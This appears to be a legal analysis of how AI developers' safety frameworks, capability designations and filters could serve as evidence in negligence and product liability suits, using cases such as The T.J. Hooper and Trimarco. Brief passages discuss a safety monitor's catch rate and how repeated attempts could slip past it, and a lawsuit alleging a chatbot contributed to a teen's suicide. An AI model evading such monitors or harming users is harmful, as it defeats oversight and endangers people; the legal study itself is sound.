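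In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed a plaintiff in a strict liability case to use a manufacturer's later design change as evidence of a defect. The plaintiff was a passenger in a vehicle that plunged into a canyon, and he blamed a gear box made of a weak aluminium alloy. His lawyers told the jury that the manufacturer had switched to malleable iron three years after the accident. The court upheld the $700,000 verdict because the rule excluding such evidence applies to proof of negligence or culpable conduct, which strict liability does not require. It also thought it unrealistic that a company making tens of thousands of units would leave a defect in place, and risk more lawsuits and bad publicity, merely to keep one piece of evidence from a jury.

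Justice Clark dissented, arguing that selling a defective product breaches a legal duty and so is culpable conduct, and that manufacturers change their products for many reasons. Car makers alter hundreds of things every year, he wrote, and it would be absurd to treat each change as admitting a defect. His second argument applies well to AI developers, since each new model differs from the last in many ways. The majority's point about large producers applies to them too, because they also have strong commercial reasons to fix a dangerous model.

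Federal Rule 407 has expressly covered product defects since 1997. The victims of the September attack might therefore be able to use Firm B's October filters as evidence before a jury in a California state court but not in a federal court in the same city. They would have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product, which is contested.

Texas has a further exception, in Rule 407 of its Rules of Evidence, under which a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser of a defect in its product is admissible to prove the defect. A letter warning business customers that a filter had stopped working might qualify. A designation would fit the exception poorly, because it describes what the model can do, and a model can be dangerously capable while working as its makers intended.

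### The company's rules and the jury

American courts usually admit a company's internal policies as evidence of reasonable care but refuse to treat them as the legal standard. When a safeguard or written policy is admitted, the judge has to explain to the jury how it may use that evidence.

*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), decided by the Supreme Court of Illinois, concerned an 18-year-old who broke his leg playing college football. A doctor put the leg in a plaster cast. The patient's toes swelled, turned dark and went cold, and there was a stench in the room, but the hospital neither reviewed the doctor's work nor called in a specialist. Surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate.

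The patient argued that the hospital's own bylaws, together with licensing regulations and accreditation standards, defined its duty. The hospital answered that it owed only the care that hospitals in the area customarily gave. The court accepted neither position. It held that the bylaws helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but did not settle what reasonable care required. The court upheld a judgment of $110,000.

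The limits of this kind of evidence are clearest in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart store. Wal-Mart's manual required staff to clean up spills at once and never leave them unattended. The trial judge told the jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The jury assessed her damages at $600,000, reduced to $420,000 because she was partly at fault.

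The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial and found two mistakes in the instruction. First, a company may set rules stricter than it thinks the law requires, for example because clean floors attract customers. Second, even if the manual did reflect Wal-Mart's idea of ordinary care, the company's opinion did not matter, because the standard of care is objective. A firm can therefore be negligent even if it thinks it is being careful, and it does not raise its legal duty by aiming higher than reasonable care. The court approved of the usual rule because it "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm". If every ambitious rule became a legal minimum, it would be safest for companies to write modest ones.

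The court did not object to the manual itself, which both sides had agreed to put in evidence. Some states are stricter. The Indiana judges cited *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a New York decision that bars juries from treating the breach of an internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

### Frameworks compared with a shop manual

A shop might have a rule about mopping for the sake of appearances, but a frontier safety framework states that its purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm, so a developer can less easily argue that its thresholds had nothing to do with safety. The court's second reason still protects the developer fully. However sincerely Anthropic believed in May 2025 that ASL-3 was the right standard for Claude Opus 4, its belief did not make ASL-3 the standard of care. Anthropic also said that its policy allowed a higher level of protection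 than it was sure the model needed, and the Indiana court wanted to encourage firms to aim higher in this way.

Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. A claimant could therefore argue that the recommendations are the company's view of what a careful developer ought to do, and that the company fell short of them. Under *Wal-Mart*, the recommendations should not set the legal standard, but they might still help to show that a precaution was known and feasible.

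Disputes about scope are also likely. Wal-Mart's managers could not agree whether the manual applied to the garden area. The same dispute could arise over whether a company's framework covers models it uses only internally, or use by trusted customers for whom it relaxes the filters.

Hurwitz and Lu found the same pattern as in *Wal-Mart* across the technology cases they surveyed. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and a breach was rarely enough by itself. They expect courts to use AI standards as benchmarks for what was feasible and as support for expert witnesses, but doubt that courts will treat them as safe harbours, partly because the standards have appeared before there is much experience of accidents.

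Jurors may not keep these distinctions in mind. During jury selection in *Wal-Mart*, Wright's lawyer asked a prospective juror about the handbooks at her own workplace, and she readily agreed that someone who ignored them had fallen below what the company thought reasonable. An AI developer that breaks its own published framework can probably win the argument over the wording of the jury instruction but may still lose the case.

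### Superior knowledge

A company's high ambitions do not raise the standard of care, but its knowledge can. Under section 289 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, everyone has to recognise the risks that a reasonable person would recognise, and anyone who knows more has to use that knowledge too.

An English court took a similar position in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). A factory worker died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil, and the company's own doctor had known of the danger. The judge said that an employer may generally follow recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is unsafe. An employer that knows more than the average about a risk may have to take more than the average precautions.

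In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court treated two companies as potentially liable five years earlier than their competitors because they knew more about the risk. Knitting workers had claimed compensation for hearing loss from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90, and the court held by three votes to two that an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s. With time allowed for introducing protection, average employers could be liable only from the beginning of 1990. The two companies, Meridian and Pretty Polly, had understood by the beginning of 1983 that some workers would suffer damage below the official limit, so they were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985. The claims against them still failed because those claimants had no noise-induced hearing loss.

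The Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* notes that a firm can also become liable earlier if it merely understands the public evidence better than others do. This could matter to a developer with a strong biosecurity team, even if its competitors have read the same papers.

The jury can therefore treat Firm A's announcement as evidence of both the firm's policy and its knowledge. The policy does not set the legal standard, but what the firm knew can change how a reasonable firm in its position would have acted. The victims will want the jury to focus on that knowledge rather than on the policy, which Firm A will emphasise.

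The hedge helps Firm A somewhat. Meridian and Pretty Polly knew that noise at those levels would injure some of their workers, while Firm A knew only that it could not exclude a danger. Awareness of a possible danger can still be superior knowledge if other firms have not considered the possibility. But it probably supports a duty to investigate and take moderate precautions more easily than a duty to take the most expensive ones.

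The parties would also dispute how long a developer should have to put precautions in place. In *Baker* the Supreme Court allowed two years, whereas the Court of Appeal had allowed only six to nine months. Two years would cover several generations of AI models, so a court would more likely ask how long each safeguard takes to install. A filter takes far less time than defences against the theft of a model's weights.

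A third developer that ran no tests would know less than Firm A or Firm B, and the victims would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested. The doctrine therefore gives firms some incentive not to test too thoroughly. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, regards this as a serious weakness of relying on tort law for AI.

### Does publishing a promise create a duty?

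The law does not generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, but a party that takes on the task (a "voluntary undertaking") may have to perform it carefully. For example, *Tort Law* (2000), a survey of Indiana decisions, reports that a landlord who voluntarily assumes a duty to protect visitors from crime can be liable to them.

Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second)* covers undertakings that protect third parties. The defendant must have undertaken to provide a service to someone else, and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect the third party. It must also have failed to take reasonable care, and the failure must have led to physical harm. Finally, the claimant has to establish one of three things:

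- the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the defendant had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim;
- the victim or the other party relied on the undertaking.

Suppose Firm A's system card contains OpenAI's 2025 statement that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes the company considered. The need for protection is easy to prove, since the firm's whole framework assumes it. The first condition, that the firm provides a service to someone else, is much harder to prove. In a typical section 324A case, an inspector checks a factory's machines for its owner, and a worker gets hurt. The inspector is serving the factory, but Firm A is mostly making its own product safer, and it is not obvious whom it is serving. It could be the public at large, but a judge might think that too vague.

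The victims would also struggle with two of the three alternatives. People injured in a biological attack have almost certainly never read a system card, so they did not rely on it. Careless filtering does not usually increase the risk compared with having no filters. A good reply is that the firm might not have released the model without filters. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to withdraw a model that it could not adequately protect. If Firm A had a similar rule, the filters made the release possible, and careless filters did leave the victims worse off. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that comparison.

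A claim based on a firm's assurances to its business customers is more promising. Suppose a company builds a laboratory assistant on Firm A's model. Firm A tells the company that it need not screen for dangerous biology because Firm A already does, so the company switches off its own checks. Firm A has then provided a service that the company relied on, and may also have taken over a duty that the company owed to the public. This private assurance could therefore create more liability than a bold public statement.

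Even then, section 324A requires only reasonable care, so the promise does not become a guarantee, and a filter that misses some conversations may still be reasonable. The section also covers only physical harm to people or property, which would exclude many losses from a cyberattack. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend negligence to economic and emotional injuries when an AI model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

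Anthropic says that its roadmap goals are not hard commitments. This wording makes it harder for a court to find that the company gave an undertaking, but it does not excuse carelessness in safeguards the company already operates.

Victims may not need section 324A because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, everyone already owes a general duty of care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. An undertaking under section 324A matters most where a court decides, as some have for gun makers, that a company has no general duty to guard against criminal misuse of its product.

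### Was it worth $20 million?

Suppose the victims say that Firm A's filters were inadequate, and that it should also have paid people to review every conversation the filters flagged. Whether leaving this out was negligent depends on the cost and the danger. Judge Learned Hand reduced the comparison to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

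B < P × L

The more recent *Restatement (Third)*, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, uses the same three considerations without the algebraic formula: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

Suppose the reviewers would cost $20 million a year and prevent an attack causing $50 billion in losses. If the yearly probability of the attack is 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and leaving out the reviewers looks negligent. At 0.02%, the expected loss is only $10 million, and leaving them out looks reasonable. The expected loss equals the cost of the reviewers at 0.04%.

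"We cannot rule out" is compatible with all of these numbers. Suppose that the attack is possible only if the model has the feared capability, and that there is then a 1% chance of it each year:

| Chance that the model has the capability | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected yearly loss | Omitting a $20 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | $50 million | Looks negligent |
| 4% | 0.04% | $20 million | Evenly balanced |
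| 2% | 0.02% | $10 million | Looks reasonable |

A careful scientist could write "we cannot rule it out" about a 2% chance or a 10% chance, so a designation worded that way gives a court no probability it could use. A designation alone also gives no figure for the loss, since words such as "severe" or "catastrophic" show only that the loss would be large. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a partial exception because its COVID-19 benchmark at least suggests a scale.

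Anthropic's risk reports have to describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If a report put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand per year and described its likely scale, the victims' expert could estimate the expected harm largely from the company's own figures. If the report only described the risk as "low", the two sides would have to argue about what that meant. Either way, the company's conclusion that the benefits were worth the risk would not bind the jury, because the standard of care is objective.

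The formula would be harder to apply in a real case. The victims should count only the loss that the precaution would have prevented. If the reviewers would have stopped just 30% of attacks, their value at the higher probability falls from $50 million to $15 million, which is less than they cost. At that probability, they have to stop at least 40% to be worth the money. The burden also includes more than the firm's spending. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders, and here those include the work of biologists whose harmless questions the reviewers would delay.

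The test counts the whole $50 billion loss even if Firm A could never pay it. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, damages beyond a company's resources give it no further financial incentive to be careful, so the firm's own calculation may differ greatly from the court's.

The figures can also change between release and harm. Suppose Firm A estimated the yearly probability at 0.02% in May and reasonably decided against the reviewers. If the tester's June message about what the filters had missed should have raised the estimate to 0.1%, the expected loss would be five times larger, and continuing without the reviewers would be hard to defend by September.

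## Can one developer's designation be used against a competitor?

Suppose the September attacker used Firm B's model. Firm B has never announced that its models might be dangerous, so the victims will want to show the jury Firm A's May announcement about a model with similar test scores. They will argue that a careful developer filters such a model, as Firm A did. That argument relies on the law of custom, which concerns the usual practice of an industry. The victims must also overcome the hearsay rule, because Firm B did not write the announcement.

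### The tugs without working radios

The best-known American decision on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds the evening before, but the tugs' masters missed it because their own radio receivers did not work. Both masters testified that they would have taken shelter if they had heard such a forecast.

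Judge Learned Hand held the tugs partly responsible for lacking radios, even though most towing companies did not supply them. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but warned that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and said that courts must have the final word.

Another passage in the opinion is more useful against Firm B. Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios, so Hand found no custom at all. He wrote that in such a case a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right, "and the others too slack". The victims could therefore cite the case even if Firm A was the only developer with filters.

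Hand based the legal standard on more than the most careful company's practice, however. He also found that a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and warned of dangers a tug could not learn about in any other way. The victims would have to make a similar case for filters.

Hand also gave weight to what other tugs did that day. One master had heard an earlier forecast and sheltered, and three more tows followed him in. Hand wrote that courts seldom have such evidence of the opinion of "impartial experts", confirmed by their own conduct. Firm A's filters also reflect an expert judgement backed by conduct, but they are weaker evidence for two reasons. The masters all faced the same weather, while Firm A assessed its own model and not Firm B's. Firm A also competes with Firm B and might gain if a court made its expensive safeguards compulsory.

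### How much agreement makes a custom?

The New York Court of Appeals' *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) explained what a claimant has to prove. A tenant was severely cut in 1976 when his glass bathtub door shattered. The door was ordinary glass, but landlords had been moving to safety glass since the 1950s. The defendants' managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used plastic or safety glass for new enclosures.

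The court held that a custom need not be universal. It is enough that the practice is "fairly well defined" in the same business, so that the defendant either knew of it or was negligent not to. The court gave three reasons why such evidence is persuasive:

- it reflects the judgement and experience of many people;
- it shows that the precaution works in practice;
- it gives others a chance to learn the safer way.

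The jury must still decide whether the custom is reasonable. The court also approved the trial judge's warning that one landlord's safer practice "does not establish a standard". Firm B would want the same instruction about Firm A.

The tenant lost his $240,000 judgment because the trial judge had let the jury see a safety-glass statute that did not cover existing doors. The court ordered a new trial on liability but added that doors installed after the statute took effect could still count as evidence of a growing custom. Whether legally required conduct can show custom will also be a question for AI, because California now requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework. Firm B might argue that a framework written under legal compulsion does not show what developers think prudent, but *Trimarco* suggests that a court could still count it as evidence of custom.

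Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

### Do voluntary AI standards already have legal force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. They read the tugboat case as making reasonable practice, rather than common practice, the test. They also cite the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. A companion document on generative AI suggests that organisations plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Leading companies have acknowledged catastrophic risks, and some referred to the NIST framework in their 2023 commitments to the White House. Kierans and colleagues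 conclude that many developers without such a plan already appear to be breaching a duty of care.

The tugboat case does not support so strong a conclusion. Hand refused to let an industry define reasonable care for itself, but he did not give that power to whoever writes a standard. A court that follows him can reject NIST's suggestions as well as the industry's habits. NIST also lets organisations apply its framework as best suits their needs, which makes a breach hard to identify. And a missing plan creates liability only if having one would have prevented the harm. Later in the same paper, Kierans and colleagues correctly make the weaker claim that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding" but that courts use them to evaluate negligence claims.

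It is also close to what Hurwitz and Lu found in their survey. They searched a legal database and collected 107 cases with a relevant discussion of industry standards, a sample they describe as not comprehensive. They sorted the cases by seven questions:

- What kind of claim is it, for example negligence or a defective product?
- What is the standard supposed to prove, such as breach, knowledge or feasibility?
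- Does it come from a regulator, a standards body, a company's own policy or custom?
- Does it apply to this defendant and this risk?
- Did it exist at the relevant time?
- Has the expert witness used it reliably?
- Does a statute give it any effect beyond that of evidence?

Their finding that compliance is almost never conclusive has exceptions, mostly created by statute. Michigan, for instance, shielded makers of federally approved drugs from most liability.

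ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey section from the authors' case summaries and an outline, and Hurwitz then revised it. One footnote cites an *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which appears to combine two cases that the article cites separately elsewhere, so it is worth checking any particular case before relying on it. The main finding is more reliable because it agrees with *Trimarco* and the *Restatement*.

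Hurwitz and Lu are as cautious about young AI customs as about early AI standards, because much of custom's persuasive force comes from an industry's accumulated experience. A lack of experience undermines only the first of the *Trimarco* court's reasons for relying on custom. A filter that has run for four months still shows that filtering is possible, and rivals can already copy it.

### Getting the announcement before the jury

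Firm A's designation is an opposing-party statement only when offered against Firm A. If the victims offer it against Firm B to prove that Firm A's model might have been dangerous, or that Firm B's was, it is hearsay. The exception for statements against interest is unlikely to help them, since Firm A's staff can testify.

The most direct solution is to question those staff under oath. Firm B could then cross-examine them, which would remove the main objection to hearsay. Firm A would probably resist because the questions would cover its test methods and trade secrets, and a judge might limit what it had to disclose.

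The victims can also use the announcement without a witness from Firm A, but only for narrower purposes. The easiest is to show that Firm B had notice of the risk, which requires evidence that someone there read the announcement, such as an email forwarding the link. Firm B can reply that the warning concerned another company's model, so the victims would also have to show that Firm B knew its own model was similar.

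Timing also matters, because an announcement made in May can show what Firm B knew in September, but one made in October cannot. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, one of the cases Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what an industry widely knew in 1974.

A court may be more willing to consider later evidence when the question is whether a safer design was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, another case from the survey, a federal appeals court let the claimants rely on a later standard for that purpose. In the Ninth Circuit and several other federal circuits, Rule 407 would not help Firm B exclude evidence of filters that Firm A added only after the attack, because those courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures.

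But if the victims offer Firm A's statement as proof that it screens every conversation, they are again relying on hearsay. They would do better to have an expert test Firm A's product and show the jury what it blocks.

Firm B may also answer that what was feasible for Firm A was not feasible for it. This would be a serious argument if Firm B had published its model's weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters. The victims would then have to argue that Firm B should not have released the weights at all, and Firm A's use of filters would be weak evidence for that.

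Under Federal Rule 703, an expert witness can base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. Specialists in AI safety do read other companies' system cards, so a judge would probably let an expert rely on them. The side that calls the expert can disclose the material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This reverses the usual balance under Rule 403, which favours admission.

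The judge must also find the expert's method reliable under Rule 702. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a judge excluded testimony on warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without applying it. An expert who only told the jury that Firm A had designated its model would risk the same result. A better expert would apply a stated threshold to Firm B's test results and explain why a careful developer would have acted. Some judges have also refused to let claimants use workplace safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. A framework written for companies that train models may likewise be a poor guide to what a firm that only builds an app on a model should do.

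### Is there a custom among AI developers?

The custom the victims need to prove is adding effective safeguards to models with this level of ability, because a filter might have prevented the attack. Firm B's failure to publish a designation did not injure anyone by itself. Publishing frameworks and making designations are only indirect evidence of the custom of adding safeguards.

On paper, the custom looks fairly strong. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR compared the contents of the twelve in its December 2025 count:

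| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

If Firm B had signed the Seoul commitments, the victims could quote its own promise as an opposing-party statement. If it had not, they could still argue that twelve published policies amount to a fairly well-defined practice.

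Firm B's reply would be that the policies share a vocabulary more than a practice. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, in the versions that METR compared, show how much they differ:

| Developer | Who receives the help | What the help must do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons | None |
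| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Help them create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Add to expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people, or experts | Help with known threats, or with novel ones for experts | None |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Enable them to develop a biological weapon | None |

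Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an attacker's resources and OpenAI's on an attacker's skill, so the two companies could disagree about a model that helps a well-funded amateur. Companies also use "High" differently. Help for a novice that counts as High at OpenAI might count as High or Critical at Microsoft, depending on whether the novice is "medium-skilled" or "low-skilled". One careful company could therefore designate a model that another careful company would not.

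Test results are no easier to compare. Suppose Firm A tests a version of its model without safety training, and it answers 58 of 100 biology questions correctly. Firm B tests its finished product, which refuses 50 of the questions and gets 30 of the other 50 right. Firm B reports a score of 30, but its model was right on 60% of the questions it attempted. If it would have done as well on the rest, it is about as capable as Firm A's model. But the refused questions may have been the hardest, in which case the 60% figure overstates its capability. An expert would need to run the same tests on both models under the same conditions.

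Written policies also do not prove what companies do. Staff may skip a test that their framework requires when they face a deadline, and a company without a framework may have good filters. Citing a 2024 review, Kierans and colleagues wrote that many developers seemed to have no plan for halting a dangerous system. METR later counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, which narrows the gap in written plans but does not show that any developer would stop. Policies can change too. Anthropic, a leading developer, rewrote its policy in 2026, and the text no longer always describes what the company will do alone.

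The tenant in *Trimarco* had expert testimony and an admission by the defendants' own managing agent, as well as safety bulletins. The victims here would look for a similar witness, such as a safety manager at Firm B who agrees under questioning that other developers screen for dangerous biology. With such evidence, a court would probably let the jury consider a custom of applying some safeguards to highly capable models. It would be much harder to prove a custom of applying Firm A's particular safeguards at Firm A's particular threshold. For that claim, the victims would do better to rely on the "too slack" passage in *The T.J. Hooper*, which does not require a custom.

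### When the cautious firm points to laxer rivals

Now suppose the attacker used Firm A's model, and the victims say that its filters were too weak. Firm A would answer that Firm B, and perhaps others, released similar models with no filters. The New York Court of Appeals accepted in *Trimarco* that conforming to an accepted practice may establish due care, citing an old case about a railway that had followed custom in leaving the switch on a temporary siding unlocked. If following a custom helps a defendant, doing more than the custom requires should help it more.

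Firm A would face the same problems of proof as the victims of Firm B. One rival's practice does not establish an industry custom, whether that practice is lax or careful. Developers also seldom disclose missing safeguards, so Firm A might need its rivals' internal records. Even if it proved that the whole industry was lax, the jury could find, as Hand did, that the industry's custom fell short of reasonable care. Firm A's designation would make that finding easier, since it shows that the firm knew of a risk its rivals may not have recognised.

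Doctors get more protection, because American courts almost always treat a doctor who followed customary practice as not negligent (Gibson, 2008, *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*). A rare exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held an eye specialist liable for not giving a younger patient a simple glaucoma test. Experts testified that the profession did not require the test for patients that age, but a later study indicated that a high percentage of specialists had been giving it anyway. Professionals can be wrong about what their own colleagues do, and AI developers, who see much less of each other's work, could be too.

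Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI developers will get the deference that doctors do, partly because AI engineers are not a licensed profession that regulates itself. Comparing itself with rivals may help Firm A more on punitive damages. Courts in the survey generally rejected them when defendants had complied with industry standards, because compliance suggests that the defendant did not consciously disregard the danger. Firm A could use this argument even if the jury found its filters inadequate.

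### Could caution raise the bar for everyone?

If juries can use Firm A's precautions against Firm B, other developers may copy those precautions for fear of being sued. The precautions then become customary, and a firm that wants to be clearly safe from liability has to do even more. Gibson calls this doctrinal feedback. He illustrates it with a doctor who is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an ultrasound to protect herself from a lawsuit. Once enough doctors do the same, skipping the ultrasound looks negligent, and the cautious doctor starts ordering biopsies as well.

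Gibson identifies two conditions for the ratchet. The law must take its standard from what people do, and what people do must consistently differ from what the law requires. The size of the effect depends heavily on how closely the law follows practice, as an invented example shows. Suppose reasonable care really costs 100, every firm spends 10% more than the law requires, and courts treat average spending as the new requirement. The requirement rises to 110, then 121, and reaches 195 after seven rounds. If courts instead give custom half the weight and give the other half to their own estimate of costs and benefits, which stays at 100, the requirement rises to 105, then to about 108, and never passes 112.

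Outside medicine, judges and juries can decide for themselves what reasonable care requires, so an unnecessary precaution does not become compulsory for AI developers just because it is common. Firm B could tell the jury that Firm A's filters block thousands of legitimate biologists and stop hardly anyone dangerous. If the jury agreed, it could ignore Firm A's practice even if every other developer had copied it. Jurors may still give custom more weight than the law does, and Gibson accepts that custom can be influential even where courts do not formally defer to it.

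Developers also have less reason than doctors to take excessive care. Gibson draws on a 1984 model by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, in which people exceed a vague legal standard when extra care costs little and they might be held liable even after meeting the standard. They fall short of it when cutting corners is profitable and liability is unlikely. Insurance pays for many of a doctor's extra tests, while a developer bears the cost of delayed releases and frustrated customers itself. The victims of a misused model may also never be able to trace the harm to it. Gibson points out that widespread carelessness can lower the standard too. That seems the greater danger for AI, and Hand's refusal to let a trade set its own test is the main protection against it.

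Differences between firms slow the ratchet in either direction, because it needs many of them to move the same way. An upward ratchet would not necessarily be bad. Gibson objects that it makes people pay for precautions that are not worth their cost, but if most developers currently take less care than a cost-benefit test would require, copying Firm A would at first bring them closer to the right level. The ratchet would lose its effect under strict liability, because a court would no longer need to ask how careful other firms had been.

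## What does a designation do to a product liability claim?

In a product liability claim, the victim has to prove a defect in the product instead of carelessness by the firm. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from the maker's own design, like a bottle with a crack in it;
- a design defect, which every unit shares;
- a warning defect, where the maker leaves out information that people need to avoid a danger.

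The manufacturer's care is irrelevant only to claims about manufacturing defects. For design and warning claims, most American courts ask what risks the manufacturer could foresee and what it could reasonably have done about them, so much of the evidence that proves negligence is useful in these claims too.

A designation could matter even for a manufacturing defect, because the system card describes the intended design. Suppose Firm A's card states that filters screen every conversation, but a configuration error switches them off for some customers. Those customers received a product that departed from its design, and the victims would not have to show that anyone was careless. They could not make this argument about a working filter that missed a dangerous conversation, since Firm A did not design it to catch everything.

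### Are AI models products?

A designation matters to a product liability claim only if the model is a product. Developers argue that they provide a service or publish speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, but on 21 May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, not in the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that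 First Amendment protection for chatbot output would probably defeat most tort claims.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) links *Garcia* to earlier litigation over social media addiction, in which courts looked at how particular features worked. But the judge in *Garcia* decided only that the claim could go ahead, and her ruling does not bind other courts. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that she refused a request for an early appeal in July 2025.

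Developers still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. Facing three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a May 2026 motion, Google argued that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on either motion yet.

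The distinction between design and ideas would be central to a case about the September attack. A victim who says that the model gave the attacker a recipe is complaining about information, but the complaint is about design if the victim says that the firm released the model without a filter. A designation supports the design complaint because it describes an ability that engineers measured and a safeguard they built in response. Firm B would answer that this complaint is also about information, because a filter only controls which information gets out, and *Garcia* does not settle the question.

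Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence as the main basis for liability, finds product liability limited in scope when a developer stores or transmits a model's weights, releases them openly, gives private access to a model or uses it internally. He also criticises its focus on consumers, since the people injured by a misused model are often not its customers. But he would borrow its malfunction doctrine, so that a claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much like a criminal or clearly fails to meet legitimate safety expectations. A developer's published assurances would then help to show which expectations were legitimate.

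### A safer design that already exists

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A designation with working safeguards provides much of the evidence, because it identifies the risk and describes a filter already in use. If the attacker used Firm B's model, the victims could present Firm A's product as the safer alternative.

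The victims would also have to show that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent caught about 84% of the dangerous conversations in a deliberately hard test. Suppose Firm B could have installed an equally good filter, and the attacker needed only one conversation to get through. The filter would probably have stopped an attacker who tried once. If the attacker tried four times and the attempts were independent, its chance of stopping all four would be 0.84⁴, or just under 50%, which is too low to meet that standard. Banning an account after the first flagged conversation would improve those odds, so the victims should present the filter and the bans as one design.

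The effect of a hedged designation can depend on who bears the burden of proof. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

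Suppose the victims blame Firm A for leaving out the $20 million team of human reviewers. That decision looked negligent if the chance of the feared capability was 10%, and reasonable if it was 2%. If the evidence doesn't show which figure is right, the victims lose a negligence claim because they have the burden of proof. Under the second *Barker* test, Firm A would lose, because the burden shifts to it once the victims prove causation. "We cannot rule out" is therefore a much weaker defence in a California product case.

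Firm A might want to tell the jury that its filters were better than most of the industry's. Hurwitz and Lu note that the use of standards in product cases often depends on the type of defect and on how far the state allows negligence concepts in strict liability. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, one of the stricter states, upheld the exclusion of a scaffold maker's evidence that it had complied with industry standards. A court that took the same approach to frontier safety frameworks would keep out some of Firm A's most sympathetic evidence.

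### The announcement as a warning

Both sides can use a designation in a warning claim. The victims would use it to argue that Firm A knew of the danger by May. Firm A would reply that it disclosed the danger as soon as it knew, and that its announcement served as the warning.

Whether this reply works depends on who needed the warning. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on Firm A's model might read the system card and add its own checks, but most ordinary customers will never open it. A warning must also be accurate to be adequate, so the June message about the filters could undermine the May announcement. Many American courts require a seller to warn customers about some dangers it discovers after the sale, and a firm that hosts its own model can reach its customers easily.

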